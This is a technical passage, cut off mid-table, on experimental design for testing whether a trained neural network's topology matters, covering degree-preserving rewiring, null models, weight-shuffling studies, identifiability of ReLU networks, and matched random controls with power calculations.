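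Fu and colleagues proved a bound for every mask, with a proof that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro generated and that they formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. For a mask with r rows and c columns, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the uniform distribution is at most

[r(r − 1)/2] × [c(c − 1)/2] × (log N + log(1/ε)),

where N is the number of masks with the same row and column sums. For the 128-by-128 mask this comes to hundreds of billions of steps. The bound has to cover extreme cases, such as a mask that permits only one swap, and it applies to a slower version of the algorithm that picks two rows and two columns at random. In a sparse mask, most such picks contain nothing to swap.

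In practice, researchers use rules of thumb to choose the number of swaps. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues, 2026), a study of brain wiring, describes ten swaps per edge as usual. For the mask above, that is about 16,400 swaps, compared with about 12,000 under the m log m heuristic.

The effect of such a rule depends on whether it counts attempted or successful swaps, which *Fast generation of random connected graphs with prescribed degrees* distinguishes. If a mask contains a share p of the possible connections, spread fairly evenly, a proposed swap succeeds with probability of about (1 − p)². Ten attempts per edge therefore move the average edge about 16 times when 10 per cent of connections are present, but only 0.2 times when 90 per cent are.

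Monitoring the randomisation is safer. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* describes standard checks that track a graph statistic and compare its variation within one run with its variation between several runs. A simple statistic for a mask is the share of original connections still in place, which should fall to about p, the overlap expected by chance.

### Fully connected layers

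The algorithm cannot change a fully connected layer. Whichever connections a→b and c→d it picks, a→d and c→b already exist, so every swap would create a duplicate edge and step 2 rejects it. No other algorithm that preserves the row and column sums can change the layer either, because the all-ones mask is the only one with those sums. Goñi and colleagues note the same obstacle in a fully linked acyclic network, where every edge that the order permits is already present.

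A sparse mask can also be the only mask with its degrees, so that no swap is possible. This happens if sending unit a connects to receiving units b and d, and sending unit c connects only to b. The same is true of any larger mask whose sending units can be ordered so that each one's targets include all the targets of the next.

Without removing edges or moving them to other layers, an experimenter can therefore randomise a fully connected layer only by changing which weight goes on which edge. The table compares the usual options for a layer's weight matrix, with sending units as rows and receiving units as columns.

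| Procedure | What it keeps | What it randomises | In a fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all entries, including zeros | Number of connections in the layer; set of weight values | Mask, degrees, weight placement, total weight at each unit | Changes only weight placement |
| Shuffle only the non-zero entries | Mask, and so all degrees and unweighted topology; set of weight values | Weight placement, total weight at each unit | Same as shuffling all entries |
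| Shuffle within each row | Each sending unit's out-degree, outgoing weight values and their total | Which units receive them; in-degrees and total incoming weights | Changes only weight placement |
| Shuffle within each column | Each receiving unit's in-degree, incoming weight values and their total | Which units send them; out-degrees and total outgoing weights | Changes only weight placement |
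| Swap edges of the mask | All in-degrees and out-degrees; set of weight values | Which units connect; weight placement | Impossible |

None of these procedures keeps all the lower-order statistics, because each changes the total weight at some units. Suppose a→b has weight 3 and c→d has weight 1, and a swap replaces them with a→d and c→b. If a→d gets the weight of 3, the outgoing totals don't change, but d's incoming total rises by 2 and b's falls by 2. If c→b gets it instead, the incoming totals don't change but the outgoing ones do. A search over many placements can bring all the totals close to their original values, but usually can't match them exactly.

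Shuffling only the non-zero entries of a sparse layer preserves its unweighted topology, so any loss of performance must come from weight placement. Shuffling all the entries changes both the topology and the weight placement, and a further control is needed to tell how much of the loss comes from each.

### Separating wiring from weight placement

Bertamini and colleagues supply that control. They worked with reservoir networks, in which units feed back into one another through fixed connections and training adjusts only a final readout. The state x of the reservoir at time t + 1 is

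x(t + 1) = (1 − α)x(t) + α tanh(Wx(t) + W_in u(t) + b),

where u(t) is the input, W holds the fixed internal weights, W_in the input weights and b a set of constants, and α controls how quickly the state changes. The readout is a linear function of the state. Because W never learns, reservoirs are a convenient way to test whether a given wiring diagram is useful in itself.

Earlier researchers had built W from human connectomes, which are maps of the connections between brain regions, and found that these performed better than rewired versions. Bertamini and colleagues point out that the rewiring changed both which regions connect and which connection carries which weight.

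Let s(A) be the score of the original network A, and let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the rewired networks. The usual z-score is (s(A) − μ)/σ. Now keep the original wiring but redistribute its weights by the same rule that the null model uses, and call the average score over many such redistributions s̄(A). Adding and subtracting s̄(A) gives

z = (s̄(A) − μ)/σ + (s(A) − s̄(A))/σ.

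The first fraction, the wiring term, compares the original wiring with rewired versions when both carry weights placed by the same rule. The second, the weight-placement term, compares the original weights with redistributed ones on the same wiring. Averaging over several redistributions matters because a single one adds noise of about one z-unit, enough to reverse the sign of the wiring term for some brains. Bertamini and colleagues recommend at least 25 redistributions.

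The study applied the formula to 200 adult connectomes of 83 regions each, in which a connection's weight is the number of nerve-fibre paths reconstructed from brain scans. The task, NARMA-10, was to predict the output of a nonlinear system from its input. The three null models rewire the connections in the same way but place the weights differently.

| Null model | Where it places the weights | Average wiring term | Share of the z-score due to weight placement |
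|---|---|---|---|
| Degree-preserving | At random | +0.70 | 28% |
| Annealed | Where they nearly preserve each region's total weight | +1.31 | 56% |
| Rank-matched | Largest weights between regions with the largest total weights | +2.63 | 75% |

Against the degree-preserving null, for example, the average z-score was +0.98, of which +0.70 came from wiring and +0.28 from weight placement. The wiring of the connectomes therefore helped, but by less than the usual comparison suggests. In a separate memory test, five adult connectomes appeared to do worse than their degree-preserving nulls, with an average z-score of −2.76, but matching the weight rule reversed this conclusion, giving a wiring term of +0.30.

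The share for the rank-matched null is large because of how the weights were rescaled. Before each run, the researchers rescaled W so that its largest eigenvalue, which affects how long activity persists, was the same for every network. The rank-matched null concentrates large weights among the same few regions, which raises that eigenvalue, so the rescaling shrinks all its weights. In five adult connectomes, the average total weight per region after rescaling was 0.49 for the originals and 0.26 for their rank-matched nulls. The nulls therefore performed worse for a reason unrelated to which regions connect.

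Bertamini and colleagues tested whether the weight-placement term arises only because the null model reassigns the weights. On five connectomes, they kept each weight attached to its edge during the swaps. The wiring term was +1.05, compared with +1.15 when they reassigned the weights. After ten swaps per edge, even a weight that stayed with its edge connects regions unrelated to its original ones.

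The percentages depend on the largest eigenvalue. When the researchers varied it from 0.5 to 1.4 in 20 connectomes, the share due to weight placement ranged from 5 to 33 per cent for the degree-preserving null and from 3 to 91 per cent for the annealed one. At 0.5, weight placement hid the effect of wiring, so the ordinary z-score against the degree-preserving null was almost zero (+0.02) even though the wiring term was +0.27.

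The wiring term depends on how the researchers fit the readout. When they penalised large readout weights much more strongly, the term's average in five adult connectomes fell from +1.10 to +0.04 against the degree-preserving null. The term's scale, σ, is also imperfect because it includes variation from weight placement. Among 524 newborn connectomes, redistributing the weights on unchanged wiring changed the score slightly more than drawing entirely new degree-preserving nulls did.

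The formula holds for any weighted network and any score, including the accuracy of a trained feedforward network. In a fully connected layer, degree-preserving rewiring always returns the original mask. Each null network is then just the original wiring with redistributed weights, so the mean score of the null networks, μ, is the same quantity as s̄(A). It follows that

(s̄(A) − μ)/σ = 0 and z = (s(A) − s̄(A))/σ.

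In a dense layer, the wiring term is zero by construction, regardless of the task or how well the network has learned it. If shuffling the layer's weights makes accuracy collapse, the drop reflects only weight placement. In a network with both dense and sparse layers, only the sparse layers can contribute to the wiring term.

For a sparse layer, the experimenter can estimate both terms by testing the original mask and the rewired masks with weights placed by the same rule. But if redistributing the trained weights already reduces accuracy to chance with the original mask, the rewired masks can hardly do worse, so the estimated wiring term will be close to zero even if the wiring matters.

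## Why rewiring damages a trained network whatever its topology does

A simple example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and two hidden units between them, h₁ and h₂. Its four connections, x₁→h₁, x₂→h₂, h₁→y₁ and h₂→y₂, all have weight 1, and the constants bⱼ are zero. The hidden units apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For positive inputs, y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, so a classifier that picks the larger output identifies the larger input.

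A double-edge swap now replaces x₁→h₁ and x₂→h₂ with x₁→h₂ and x₂→h₁. The network still consists of two separate paths. Every unit has the same degrees and total weight as before, β₀ is still 2 and β₁ is still 0. The two graphs differ only in their labels, so no topological statistic can distinguish them. But now y₁ = x₂ and y₂ = x₁, so the classifier is wrong whenever the inputs differ. Because the topology is unchanged, it can't explain why accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero.

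The same can happen in a network of any size. Suppose that each input unit carries one pixel of an image, and an experimenter swaps all the outgoing connections of two of these units. The topology stays the same because only two labels in the graph have been exchanged. But the learned function depends on which input is which, and the hidden units now receive the wrong pixels.

### Changes that preserve the function

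A second swap repairs the small network. Replacing h₁→y₁ and h₂→y₂ with h₁→y₂ and h₂→y₁ gives the paths x₁→h₂→y₁ and x₂→h₁→y₂, which compute the original function. Together, the two swaps make the hidden units trade places, each taking all its connections with it. Reordering a layer's hidden units this way never changes what a feedforward network computes, provided each unit also keeps its constant.

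ReLU networks allow one other change of this kind. For any λ > 0, ReLU(λz) = λ ReLU(z), so multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and constant by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, with λ = 10, a unit with incoming weights 2 and −1, constant 3 and outgoing weight 4 has the same effect as one with incoming weights 20 and −10, constant 30 and outgoing weight 0.4.

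Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, set out both rules formally. If hidden unit i moves to position π(i) and has scale λᵢ, then the new weight on the connection π(i)→π(j) is

wᵢⱼλⱼ/λᵢ,

and the new constant at π(j) is λⱼbⱼ. Inputs and outputs stay in place and have scale 1. Rescaling changes the sizes of the weights, and hence any graph built from those sizes, but not the function.

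A random shuffle is very unlikely to just reorder the hidden units. If the 20 weights of a fully connected 3-4-2 network all differ, shuffling the weights separately between each pair of adjacent node layers can produce 12! × 8! arrangements, or about 19 trillion. Only 4! = 24 of them reorder the original network's hidden units, even if we ignore the constants, so the chance of getting one is about one in 800 billion. Allowing for rescaling hardly improves the odds, because rescaling normally changes the set of weight values, which a shuffle preserves.

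### When no other changes are possible

The other arrangements might still compute the same function for some less obvious reason. Identifiability theorems address this possibility. A network's parameters (its weights and constants) are identifiable if every other setting that gives the same function in the same architecture differs from them only by reordering and rescaling.

The proofs for ReLU networks use the geometry of the function. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a different linear formula in each. The formula changes at a border where some hidden unit switches on or off. The border is flat for a unit in the first hidden layer, but a deeper unit's border can bend where it crosses an earlier unit's border, because the earlier unit's switching changes the deeper unit's input. We can often use the positions and bends of the borders to work out which layer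 each unit belongs to and what its incoming weights are, up to scale.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) reviews the earlier results and adds a condition under which a network's behaviour on only part of the input space is enough to fix its parameters. Rolnick and Kording had shown how to reconstruct a network from its function if each unit's border crosses the borders of all units in the adjacent hidden layers. Phuong and Lampert had shown that, when no layer is wider than the one before it, some parameters are identifiable among all those that satisfy a mild technical condition.

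The broadest result is in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, May 2026), which proved that every fully connected architecture with at least two units in its input layer and in each hidden layer has an open set of identifiable parameters. "Open" means that all settings close enough to one in the set are also in the set. It follows that the maximum number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A 3-4-2 network has 20 weights and six constants, so its maximum is 26 − 4 = 22. The four subtracted correspond to the scales of the four hidden units.

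So if a network is identifiable, any rearrangement of its weights must change the function unless the result is equivalent to the original by reordering and rescaling. But the theorem doesn't establish that every trained network is identifiable. The "most" in the title refers to architectures, and Grillo and Montúfar leave open how much of the parameter space the identifiable settings occupy, so training might end outside them. Sparse networks may also fail to be identifiable because setting many weights to exactly zero confines a network to a lower-dimensional subset of the parameter space, which an open set can miss entirely.

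A network with no superfluous units can still be unidentifiable. Grillo and Montúfar consider architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer. Each of these also has an open set of parameters that still have extra freedom, even though no smaller network (one with fewer hidden units in some layer and no more in any other) computes the same function. In their construction, two units in the last hidden layer are switched on for every input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the pair passes on two linear combinations of the previous layer's outputs. We can replace these with other combinations, for instance by adding a little of one to the other, and adjust the outgoing weights to compensate.

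A shuffle can change a network's function without making the network less accurate, because the old and new functions may make different errors at the same rate or differ only on inputs that never occur. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also cite a proof that networks can compute nearly the same function without having similar parameters, even after reordering and rescaling. So identifiability makes it unlikely that a shuffle leaves the function intact, but only experiments can show how much the shuffle reduces accuracy.

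### How much depends on the arrangement

Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, trained image classifiers purely by rearranging their initial random weights. Adam, a standard training algorithm, first adjusts the weights for a number of steps. The method then ranks each unit's incoming weights by their adjusted values and replaces them with the unit's original values in the same rank order. After many such rounds, every unit has the same set of incoming weight values it started with, but on different connections.

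On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a network trained in this way misclassified about 0.24 per cent of the test images, slightly fewer than the same network trained with Adam alone. The same values in their initial order would have done no better than guessing. In other experiments the method usually performed slightly worse than Adam, so the exact values have some effect on performance.

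Qiu and Suda also tried giving every connection the same weight. They took a network that links pixels directly to the ten digits, removed 40 per cent of its connections at random and set all the others to 0.08. Training could then only move connections, so everything the network learned is in its wiring. It still reached about 85.5 per cent accuracy. That accuracy depends on which pixels connect to which digit. The network's topology doesn't explain it, since relabelling the pixels would preserve the topology but ruin the classifier.

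Cai, Chen and Qiao (2025), in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, proved a related result for networks with one input, one output and one hidden layer. Their network computes

f(x) = Σₖ [pₖ ReLU(x − bₖ) + qₖ ReLU(bₖ − x)],

where b₁, …, bₙ are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The outgoing weights pₖ and qₖ must be the numbers ±b₁, …, ±bₙ in some order. For any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 and any margin of error, there is a width n and an order of the weights that approximates the function within that margin. Once we know the width, we know the wiring and the full list of weight values, so only their order can carry information about the function.

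The arrangement of weights matters early in training too. In an experiment from *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020), shuffling the weights within each layer after 500 or 2,000 training steps removed any advantage those steps had produced. Networks trained further from the shuffled weights did no better than networks trained from the original random weights.

### Accuracy after shuffling trained weights

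Three studies measured what happens when researchers disturb the weights of a trained network, leave its wiring alone and don't retrain it.

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained fully connected networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to distinguish two kinds of image. On MNIST, the easy task was telling 0 from 7 and the hard one was telling 7 from 9. They then randomised the weights in seven ways, and repeated the procedure for 100 separately trained networks. Because the networks were fully connected, none of these randomisations could change the unweighted topology.

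Four of the seven methods moved positive and negative weights to new places, and all four reduced accuracy to chance, even on the easy task. One of them did so despite preserving each unit's number of positive and negative connections. The other three methods kept the sign of every connection and shuffled only the sizes of the weights. The simplest of these barely changed accuracy on the easy task but reduced it sharply on hard ones. For the pair 7 and 9, accuracy fell by nearly 50 percentage points, which leaves a two-way classifier close to guessing.

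Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, tested sparse networks with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and a dense output layer. The networks had 1 per cent of the possible connections up to the third hidden layer. After training, they grouped each layer's weights into bins of similar values and shuffled only within the bins, so wider bins let less similar weights swap positions. Accuracy fell very fast on all four image datasets as the bins widened.

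Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, replaced the weights of one layer at a time with fresh random values. In a network with three hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST, doing this to any layer reduced accuracy to chance. But when they reset a layer to the random values it had before training, only the first layer was very sensitive.

A layer's initial values contain no information about the task, and neither do fresh random values from the same distribution. The initial values probably still work because the other layers adapted to them during training. If so, a layer's weights are useful because they fit the weights around them, and rewiring breaks this fit.

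### Why a collapse favours neither hypothesis

Let T be the hypothesis that a trained network's function depends on some topological feature, and N the hypothesis that it doesn't. An experimenter removes the feature by rewiring, and accuracy collapses (C). By Bayes' rule,

P(T | C)/P(N | C) = [P(C | T)/P(C | N)] × [P(T)/P(N)].

The collapse supports T only to the extent that it is more probable under T than under N. If the function depends on the feature, we should expect a collapse. But the measurements above show that moving trained weights often causes one even when the topology stays the same, so P(C | N) is also high.

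Suppose the rewiring would ruin 99 per cent of networks that depend on the feature and 98 per cent of those that don't. The ratio P(C | T)/P(C | N) is then about 1.01. Someone who gave T a probability of 50 per cent before the experiment should raise it to about 50.3 per cent. If the figures were 80 and 10 per cent, the same observation would raise it to 89 per cent. Simulated cortex may be closer to the second case, because it has no learned task for the rewiring to disrupt.

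Testing more rewired copies doesn't solve the problem. If they all perform near chance, the original will beat them by many standard deviations, but this only confirms that rewiring reliably damages the network. The collapse isn't evidence against T either. The feature may well be essential, but this experiment can't establish whether it is.

### When rewiring does little harm

Some rewirings leave the function intact. Suppose a swap replaces a→b and c→d with c→b and a→d, and b and d keep their old incoming weights, w and v. If a and c have outputs x_a and x_c, b's input sum changes by w(x_c − x_a) and d's changes by v(x_a − x_c). In the two-path network, w = v = 1, so both changes are as large as the difference between the inputs.

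Both changes are zero if a and c always have the same output. They might be duplicates, with identical incoming weights and constants, or dead units that never switch on. The swap is also harmless if b and d have no influence on the output. As Stock and Gribonval point out, if all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, changing its incoming weights and constant doesn't affect the network's output. But a double-edge swap affects two receiving units, so one such unit isn't enough.

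Whole layers can be redundant as well. In residual networks, Zhang and colleagues could replace the weights of some blocks with random values with little effect on performance, perhaps because most of the signal bypasses the block through its skip connections. But in smaller residual networks, many blocks became sensitive on a harder task, and in a 152-layer network, resetting all the individually unimportant layers at once gave poor results. Jankowski and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on finding names in text. It still performed reasonably well when they shuffled one layer at a time, using a shuffle that had reduced their small classifiers to chance. They also attribute this resilience to the residual connections.

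A very small rewiring may do little harm, since one swap changes the inputs to only two units. But Sulyok and colleagues reduced accuracy to its minimum by removing only the strongest few per cent of connections, so misplacing those few could also do a lot of harm.

*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) found a large effect from an even smaller change in trained models of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. Scaling all weights up or down by 1 per cent, whichever was worse, raised the median error of 16 networks from 3.0° to 21.1°. Networks with shuffled wiring were as fragile as those with real wiring, so the fragility is not evidence for the real wiring. These networks hold a heading over 40 steps, which lets errors build up. In a feedforward ReLU network without bias terms, the same scaling would multiply all outputs by a common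 factor and would not change which output is largest.

We learn more when a network stays accurate after a rewiring that removed the feature than when its accuracy collapses. A single such case shows that the network can reach that accuracy without the feature, which refutes the claim that its function requires the feature.

In a comparable case, Sulyok and colleagues deleted connections instead of rewiring them. Deleting the weakest 80 per cent reduced their networks' accuracy only slightly. The sparse layers have about 27,840 connections among 3,784 units, so they contain at least 24,057 independent loops. The deletion leaves about 5,570 connections, so at most about 5,570 independent loops remain, because a graph can't have more independent loops than edges. More than three quarters of the loops were therefore lost, and the trained networks could still classify images without them. The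 surviving loops, which consist of stronger connections, could still matter.

If a network still performs well after rewiring, that is evidence about topology only if the rewiring changed the topology. The networks of Jankowski and colleagues that withstood shuffling on the easy task were fully connected, so their resilience is evidence about the sizes of the weights, not about the loops. Similarly, rewiring only dead units can change the graph's Betti numbers while leaving intact the structure of the part of the network that computes the output. Even a feature that a trained network can lose without harm may have helped it learn.

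## Comparing topology-destroying rewiring with matched random rewiring

Matched random rewiring measures how much harm the same amount of rewiring does when the topological feature stays intact. This comparison is needed because rewiring may ruin a trained network whether or not its topology matters. The experimenter makes two sets of rewired networks, one that loses the feature and one that keeps it. Both sets otherwise differ from the original network by the same amount. If the networks that lost the feature are damaged more, that is evidence that the feature matters.

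The results of topology-destroying rewiring are ambiguous without matched random rewiring for comparison. *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026) trained model neurons whose inputs came to form functional clusters, then shuffled the learned connections. Shuffling the inhibitory connections reduced performance to chance. But shuffling disrupts much more than the clusters, and the paper acknowledges that shuffling the excitatory connections doesn't separate the effect of losing the clusters from the effects of the other disruption.

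### The design step by step

1. Choose a feature that rewiring can change without altering the architecture or any unit's degrees, such as the number of four-edge loops between two node layers.
2. Generate many rewirings by double-edge swaps within each mask. Those that remove the feature form the test arm, and those that keep it at its original level form the matched arm.
3. Pair each test rewiring with a matched one that moves as many connections in each layer, preserves the same lower-order statistics and changes the weights by the same amount.
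4. Run all the networks on the same test inputs without retraining, and record how much accuracy each has lost.
5. Compare the two distributions of damage. The difference between their means estimates the effect of the feature.

We can check the design by hand on a small network. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output yes if at least two of them are 1. Eight connections join the inputs to four hidden units in a single ring, so each hidden unit receives two inputs. Every weight is 1, and each hidden unit computes ReLU(x + x′ − 1), which is positive only if both its inputs are 1. The network sums the hidden units and outputs yes if the total is positive. It is wrong only when exactly two inputs are 1 and they are opposite each other on the ring. This happens for two of the 16 possible input patterns, so its accuracy is 87.5 per cent.

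The ring permits 12 valid double-edge swaps. Four cut it into two loops of four edges, and the other eight leave a single ring. All 12 move two connections of weight 1 and preserve every degree and every unit's total weight. After a cut, two hidden units receive the same pair of inputs and the other two receive the remaining pair. The network then misses four of the six possible pairs, and accuracy falls to 75 per cent. After any of the other eight swaps, accuracy stays at 87.5 per cent, although four of them change which pairs the network misses. The 12.5-point difference correctly shows that the ring matters.

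### What to match

The hand-built network is easy to match because all its weights are equal. In a trained network they differ. If a swap moves two connections with weights w and v, two entries of the weight matrix drop to zero and two zeros become w and v. The size of the change ΔW, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries (the Frobenius norm), is therefore

‖ΔW‖ = √(2w² + 2v²).

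When several swaps touch different connections, the squares of their changes add up. So two arms that move connections with the same absolute weights change the weight matrix by the same amount.

An experimenter could choose connections for the matched arm with a method from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026). The researchers set 1,000 targeted weights of a language model to zero. For a random control, they sorted the weights of each matrix into ten bins by absolute size and drew as many other weights from each bin as there were targeted weights in it. The arms should also move positive and negative weights equally often, since Jankowski and colleagues found that moving the signs reduced accuracy to chance.

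The number of connections that have moved is a better measure of rewiring than the number of swaps, because later swaps can undo earlier ones. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, even a maximal degree-preserving shuffle moved only 70 per cent of the connections.

Random rewiring needs to match each layer separately because some layers are more sensitive than others. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) tested trained graph neural networks by adding random changes of equal relative size to one layer at a time. Changes to the first layer affected the loss (the error that training minimises) much more than changes to the second. A control that matches only the overall size of the change can miss this difference. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) describes a control that scatters a weight update across the network while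 preserving its exact size, and warns that this matches neither the layers nor the set of weights affected.

The total weight at each unit is harder to match, because most swaps change it. *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* describes a method for matching it approximately. The method repeatedly tries swapping two weights, and keeps the swap if it brings the totals closer to the originals. Early in the search it also keeps some swaps that make the match worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. But these swaps move weights too, so an experimenter would have to use the method in both arms and measure ‖ΔW‖ afterwards.

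One change may slightly affect many patterns of activity, while another of the same size strongly affects a single pattern. The singular values of ΔW describe this spread by measuring how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The random control in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) matches all the singular values of the change as well as its layer. Rewirings offer less freedom than arbitrary weight changes, but an experimenter can calculate the singular values of each rewiring and pair rewirings whose values are similar.

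Swaps can also change topological features other than the one chosen. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), degree-preserving rewiring of a fly's brain network removed most two-way connections and shortened the paths from sensory neurons to outputs. Neither change can happen in a strictly layered network, but the number of paths and the modularity can change, so researchers need to check for these changes in both the topology-destroying and the matched random rewiring.

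Each arm of the comparison should contain many rewirings. *DV-Lens* (2026) edited selected columns of language-model weight matrices and compared the results with those of same-sized edits to random columns. The targeted edits had the intended effect 30.82 per cent of the time and the random ones 3.13 per cent. The gap is large, but each comparison used only one random draw, so the experiment can't show how much the control would vary between draws.

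Matching the two arms on too many quantities can hide the effect being tested. If a feature matters because it shapes the outputs of the hidden units, then two arms matched on the change in those outputs could show no difference in damage. The arms should be matched on side effects of the rewiring, but not on the route by which the feature might act.

### When both arms fall to chance

The numbers in this example are invented. A sparse network sorts images into ten classes with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The topological feature being studied affects accuracy, and moving 2 per cent of the connections is enough to remove it. The experimenter tests three amounts of rewiring.

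| Connections moved | Mean accuracy, feature removed | Mean accuracy, feature kept | Difference (points) | Standard deviation in each arm (points) | Rewirings needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88% | 90% | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| 10% | 70% | 78% | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

The last column uses a standard approximation. Each arm needs about 16σ²/Δ² rewirings, where σ is the standard deviation within an arm, to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5 per cent significance level.

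When all the connections move, both topology-destroying and matched random rewiring reduce performance to chance, so the difference between them disappears even though the feature matters. This is a floor effect. Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, describe how scores cluster near a limit until the measure stops responding to what it is meant to measure. In their simulations, floor and ceiling effects biased the estimated differences between groups and could hide real effects. In the worst cases, the conclusions became both more biased and more certain.

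The invented example has the same problem. With 100 rewirings per arm, the 95 per cent confidence interval in the bottom row would run from about −0.3 to +0.3 points, which looks like precise evidence that the feature is irrelevant. An equivalence test, which researchers use to argue that two groups hardly differ, would support the same conclusion. Šimkovic and Träuble found that floor and ceiling effects bias these tests too.

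They obtained better results by transforming the data, for example with the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0 and 1. For a ten-class task, the experimenter would first have to rescale accuracy so that chance becomes 0. The transformation can help when the arms are close to chance, but no transformation can recover a difference once both arms have reached it.

The remedy is to start with very small rewirings and increase them gradually, much as Sulyok and colleagues plotted accuracy against the amount of shuffling. A difference between the two kinds of rewiring can show up at intermediate sizes, where the network is damaged but still partly works. The smallest possible step is a single swap, and *Input and Horizon Dependent Structural Fidelity in Chunk Coupled Spiking Networks* (2026) describes 19 of these on each of ten original graphs. Each swap exchanges connections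 of equal weight, so every node keeps its degrees and total weight. The researchers compared each rewired graph with its original under the same input.

Small rewirings cost statistical power. Suppose that each of k swaps adds an average of δ to the difference between the arms, and that the random effects of the swaps are independent with standard deviation s. The difference is then kδ, but the standard deviation within an arm is only s√k. Each arm needs about

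16(s√k)²/(kδ)² = 16s²/(kδ²)

rewirings, so halving the number of swaps doubles the number of networks to test. If the spread comes from a source that doesn't shrink with k, halving the swaps quadruples it. Measuring the loss instead of accuracy may save some of this effort, because the loss can change even when the predicted class doesn't.

A few swaps also can't remove a feature spread over thousands of loops. They can only weaken it, so the experimenter has to assume that removing the rest would have a similar effect.

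### How much depends on the size of the change

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos measured how the size of a disturbance affects a network. They trained ResNet-20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image-classification task. They then removed the 20 per cent of weights with the smallest absolute values and returned the rest to their values at training step 500 or 2,000. Repeating this cycle produced sparse subnetworks that could still learn well. The researchers then disturbed the early weights of these subnetworks and trained them to the end. Final accuracy therefore measured how well a subnetwork could still learn, not how much function it lost immediately.

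The researchers measured each disturbance by the standard deviation of the weight changes. Shuffling all the weights at step 500 gave 0.144, and shuffling within layers gave 0.143. Both cancelled the benefit of the early training. Shuffling within filters, the small groups of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image, gave 0.092 and did slightly less harm. Shuffling only weights of the same sign within a filter gave 0.049, and performance improved substantially. Each milder shuffle preserved more structure but also changed the weights less, and the researchers note that the smaller change alone may explain the advantage of shuffling within filters.

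They then compared all their disturbances, including added random noise, in subnetworks with 26.2 per cent of the weights left. Larger disturbances went with lower final accuracy (r = −0.672 at step 500 and r = −0.726 at step 2,000), so size accounted for about 45 and 53 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

The main exceptions combined weight signs and magnitudes from different points in training. Combining the magnitudes from step 500 with the initial signs changed the weights by 0.033 and kept part of the benefit of early training. Combining the signs from step 500 with the initial magnitudes changed them by 0.042 and kept none of that benefit.

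If a topology-destroying rewiring changes the weights more than its control does, we should expect it to do more harm even if the topology is irrelevant. The two rewirings must therefore match in how much they change the weights. But this isn't sufficient, because the exceptions show that two changes of similar size can have quite different effects.

### The C2 control

*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (Girish Kumar and Najan, 2026) gives the most explicit account of when a rewiring control can work, although it studies a different problem. It examines language models that predict the outputs of small neural networks from their raw weights. A model might do this by carrying out the network's calculation, or by recognising fingerprints, which are regularities in trained weights, such as their sizes, that correlate with what a network does. Reordering hidden units can't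 separate these explanations, because the function stays the same and both explanations predict the same correct answer. The researchers needed an edit that changes the function but preserves the fingerprints.

Their edit, C2, works on any network of the form

f(x) = Wφ(g(x)) + b,

where g(x) contains the input sums of the last hidden layer and φ is the function that each hidden unit applies. W has one row for each output and one column for each hidden unit. C2 replaces W with WP, where P is a permutation matrix, so the columns of W change places. Each hidden unit that moves now feeds the outputs through weights that used to belong to another.

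The proof that C2 preserves the layer's statistics takes a few lines. A permutation matrix satisfies PPᵀ = I, so

(WP)(WP)ᵀ = WPPᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

Permuting the columns of W leaves WWᵀ unchanged, so the singular values and Frobenius norm of W stay the same. It also preserves the set of entries, the norm of each row and the set of column norms. The output for an input x stays the same only if W(P − I)φ(g(x)) = 0, for instance if P exchanges only duplicate or dead units.

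C2 alters relations between layers because it changes which incoming and outgoing weights are paired at each hidden unit. In 19 of 24 small test networks, the sizes of a hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights agreed more closely before C2 than after. A control can match every statistic within each layer and still leave a difference in how the layers relate.

The 24 networks had four inputs, eight hidden units and three classes. The researchers selected permutations that changed the function each network computed, and these altered the predicted class for a median of 86.9 per cent of 10,000 random inputs. The networks are fully connected, so C2 caused these changes without altering the unweighted topology.

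### When the control is informative

Girish Kumar and Najan set three conditions for a C2 test, E1 to E3, and added E2s after seeing some of their results. They wrote the conditions for language models that read weights. The right-hand column adapts them to topology experiments, but this adaptation is an inference and not part of their protocol.

| Condition | Language models that read weights | Topology experiments (inferred) |
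|---|---|---|
| E1 | A strategy that uses only fingerprints predicts the target on unedited networks | The feature helps to predict performance in unedited networks, beyond lower-order statistics |
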